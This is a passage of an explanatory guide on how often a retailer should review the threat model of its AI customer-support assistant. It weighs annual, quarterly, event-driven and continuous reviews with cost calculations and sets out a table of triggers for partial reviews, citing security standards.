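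In *AI Security*, Bizzi, a company whose customers submit invoices to it, commits to refreshing its threat models every quarter, at every feature launch and after every serious incident. The dates of a company's last four completed reviews would be better evidence of what it does than a policy, which only shows what it intends to do. Without a quarterly review, many teams would probably do no review at all.

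### Annual, quarterly, event-driven or continuous

An annual review is cheap and suits a system that hardly changes. The team can afford outside testers, re-examine the whole diagram, and combine the review with the yearly checks that card-handling businesses already carry out. But if changes continued at last quarter's pace, the retailer would have to review 20 at once, some of which would have been live for almost a year. Supporters could reply that hardly anyone proposes annual reviews alone. New York's rule also requires a reassessment after any material change, which mostly solves this problem if people notice those changes.

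The case for a quarterly review is good, though largely administrative. The person who signs for accepted risks already looks at the quarter's figures, and enough new material will have built up to justify a meeting, including three monthly ATLAS releases and an OWASP round-up. A review on a fixed date also catches changes that were too small to attract attention when they were made. If a manager raises a £100 refund limit by 10% every month, no single increase looks serious, but the limit reaches £133 after a quarter and £314 after a year.

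Attacks can come at any point in the quarter, though, and a scheduled meeting can delay a repair. An engineer who notices a problem in week two may save it for week 13 because that is when the team discusses problems. The team can prevent this by treating the quarterly date as a deadline for dealing with them. The Dutch interviews suggest that an arbitrary date is easier to keep than a promise to review "when necessary".

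Event-driven reviews avoid the wait after a known change and focus on the part of the system that changed. They fail when nobody recognises that a change calls for a review. For example, if the retailer merged its chat and email histories, it would open a route to refunds without adding a source or tool that might prompt a review. Requiring a review for every edit also causes trouble, because developers will learn to describe their edits as minor.

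The usual remedy is to define the events in advance. Open Security Architecture's *RA-04 Risk Assessment Update* preserves older NIST guidance that organisations should write down specific criteria for what counts as a significant change. Software can apply some of these criteria, for instance by blocking a release whose list of tools differs from the one in the threat register. Other changes, such as customers starting to write in French, are harder to detect automatically.

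With continuous review, software compares the inventory at every release and reruns the standard attacks overnight. This finds many changes within a day, and each run costs little once the system exists. But the software may detect a change without showing why it matters. A nightly comparison would have reported that the assistant now saved notes, but someone would still have had to connect that with an old register entry on email and refunds. An application can also pass the same fixed attacks every night for months while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

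Continuous checks are still worth having because they inform people sooner and make each full review cheaper. If they halved the £10,000 cost of a review, the cheapest interval would fall from 63 days to 45. Language models that draft parts of a threat model could shorten it further. Article 9 uses the word "continuous", but the same sentence also requires regular reviews, so companies can't drop the scheduled ones.

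### Triggers with a quarterly review behind them

The retailer can combine these schedules. A review trigger is an event that requires revising part of the threat model before the next scheduled review. Triggers deal with urgent changes, and the quarterly review catches gradual drift and any triggers that people missed.

Suppose triggers catch four out of five changes, each of which gets a £500 partial review before launch, and the rest wait for the quarterly review. The average wait across all changes then falls from 45 days to nine. The daily cost falls from £336 to £196, made up of £111 for quarterly reviews, £40 for partial reviews and £45 for the changes still waiting.

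With fewer changes waiting, the cheapest gap between scheduled reviews grows to 141 days. The retailer should hesitate before extending the gap that far, because the fifth of changes that triggers miss are the ones nobody recognised as important, rather than a random sample. If each of them cost £125 a day instead of £50, the cheapest gap would be 89 days, or almost exactly three months.

A good trigger is something that a developer or manager with no security training can recognise. These would be defensible for the retailer's assistant:

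| Trigger | What to revise or retest | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a source of text, a tool or an MCP server | The new row or column of paths, and old entries that assumed it didn't exist | Before launch |
| A tool gains an argument or wider rights, or a limit on money rises | Every entry for that tool | Before the change |
| Someone removes a human approval or applies it to fewer cases | Entries that list the approval as a control | Before the change |
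| The retailer moves to a new model version | The standard attacks and the matching legitimate tests | Before the switch |
| The model starts to accept images or sound | Paths from every source that could supply them | Before the switch, or as soon as the supplier announces it |
| A new group of customers arrives, or a new language | Tests in that group's language and with its typical orders | Before launch |
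| The fingerprint of a tool description changes | The description and the paths it could affect | The tool stays off until someone has read it |
| An attack succeeds, or data reaches the wrong person | Every entry that relies on the control that failed | Contain it the same day; revise the register before closing the incident |
| An outside report describes an attack that no control would block | The affected path | The same day |
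| Someone publishes a way past a control in the register | That control | Within a week |

The standards support several of these triggers. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new model version and test its security again. It also requires organisations to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Sotiropoulos advises the operator of a chatbot to consider unused abilities, such as a model's ability to read images in an application that handles only text. That makes a new kind of input a trigger even if nobody plans to use it. Bizzi's rule is to revise the threat model before an incident closes, which is sensible because few people will return to the incident afterwards.

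ETSI's trigger is any new or changed setting, which literally includes the colour of the chat window. The requirement is only to address security risks that arise from the change, so a one-line note that the colour affects no path should be enough. The retailer's list should also give examples of changes that need no review, such as new opening hours in the returns policy. Without such examples, cautious developers will ask about every change, while busy ones won't ask at all.

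The team should compare any new limit on money with the limit at the last review rather than with last month's. If only a rise of 25% or more in a single month triggered a review, a manager could raise the limit by 10% every month without ever triggering one. If the team compares it with the limit at the last review, the third 10% rise triggers a review because the total increase reaches 33%.

A partial review might take two people an afternoon. The engineer who made the change and a facilitator fill in the new cells, search the register for old entries that depend on the changed part, and run the tests for both. The search matters most, because the new cells alone wouldn't have exposed the outdated entry on email and refunds. Because the feature isn't live yet, they can still change its design or drop it without annoying customers.

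The quarterly review then starts by checking whether the triggers worked. The PCI Security Standards Council has a similar arrangement for companies that provide services to card-handling businesses. Every three months, someone who doesn't do the work confirms that staff are carrying out tasks such as log reviews and change management, but doesn't repeat the tasks.

For the retailer, someone outside the development team could compare last quarter's changes with the records of partial reviews. Four of the five changes should have triggered a partial review (the carrier's server, saved memory, the higher refund limit and the new model). If the records cover only two of those four, the triggers are missing half of the changes they were meant to catch, and the team should find out why before it discusses anything else. Perhaps the manager who raised the refund limit had never seen the list of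 triggers.

### Applications that need fewer or more reviews

An application can go longer between reviews if it has no tools that change anything, holds nothing private, reads only text that its owner's staff wrote, and uses a fixed model version. Suppose the retailer also has an assistant that answers employees' questions from the staff handbook. Suppose too that a review costs £2,000, a change arrives every 100 days and an unreviewed change costs £5 a day. The cheapest interval is then 283 days, and reviewing yearly would cost only about 3% more. The triggers still apply. If someone adds the personnel folder, the assistant will hold private data and no longer qualify for the longer interval.

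An application that changes every other day and can run code is at the other extreme. If a review costs £10,000 and each unreviewed change loses £100 a day, the formula gives an interval of 20 days. Few teams could keep up full reviews at that pace. Automating the inventory and tests would be better, as would releasing changes in batches so that one partial review covers several.

The support assistant is in between and still gaining features, so the retailer has good reason to keep the reviews quarterly for now. If a year of reviews finds no missed triggers and overturns no old entries, the retailer could reasonably try six months, then go back to three after the first missed trigger. A company under New York's rule would still need a full risk assessment at least once a year.

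The retailer should record why it chose its interval. The PCI Security Standards Council requires this when a business sets its own frequency for certain controls. The business writes down what it is protecting, what the threats are and why the chosen frequency is enough, then checks the reasoning at least every 12 months. For the threat model, a few lines would do, with the retailer's estimates of *C*, *r* and *c* and the name of the person who made them. If the assistant made 15 changes in a quarter instead of five, and the other estimates were unchanged, that person could quickly see that the formula now gave 49 days instead of 90.
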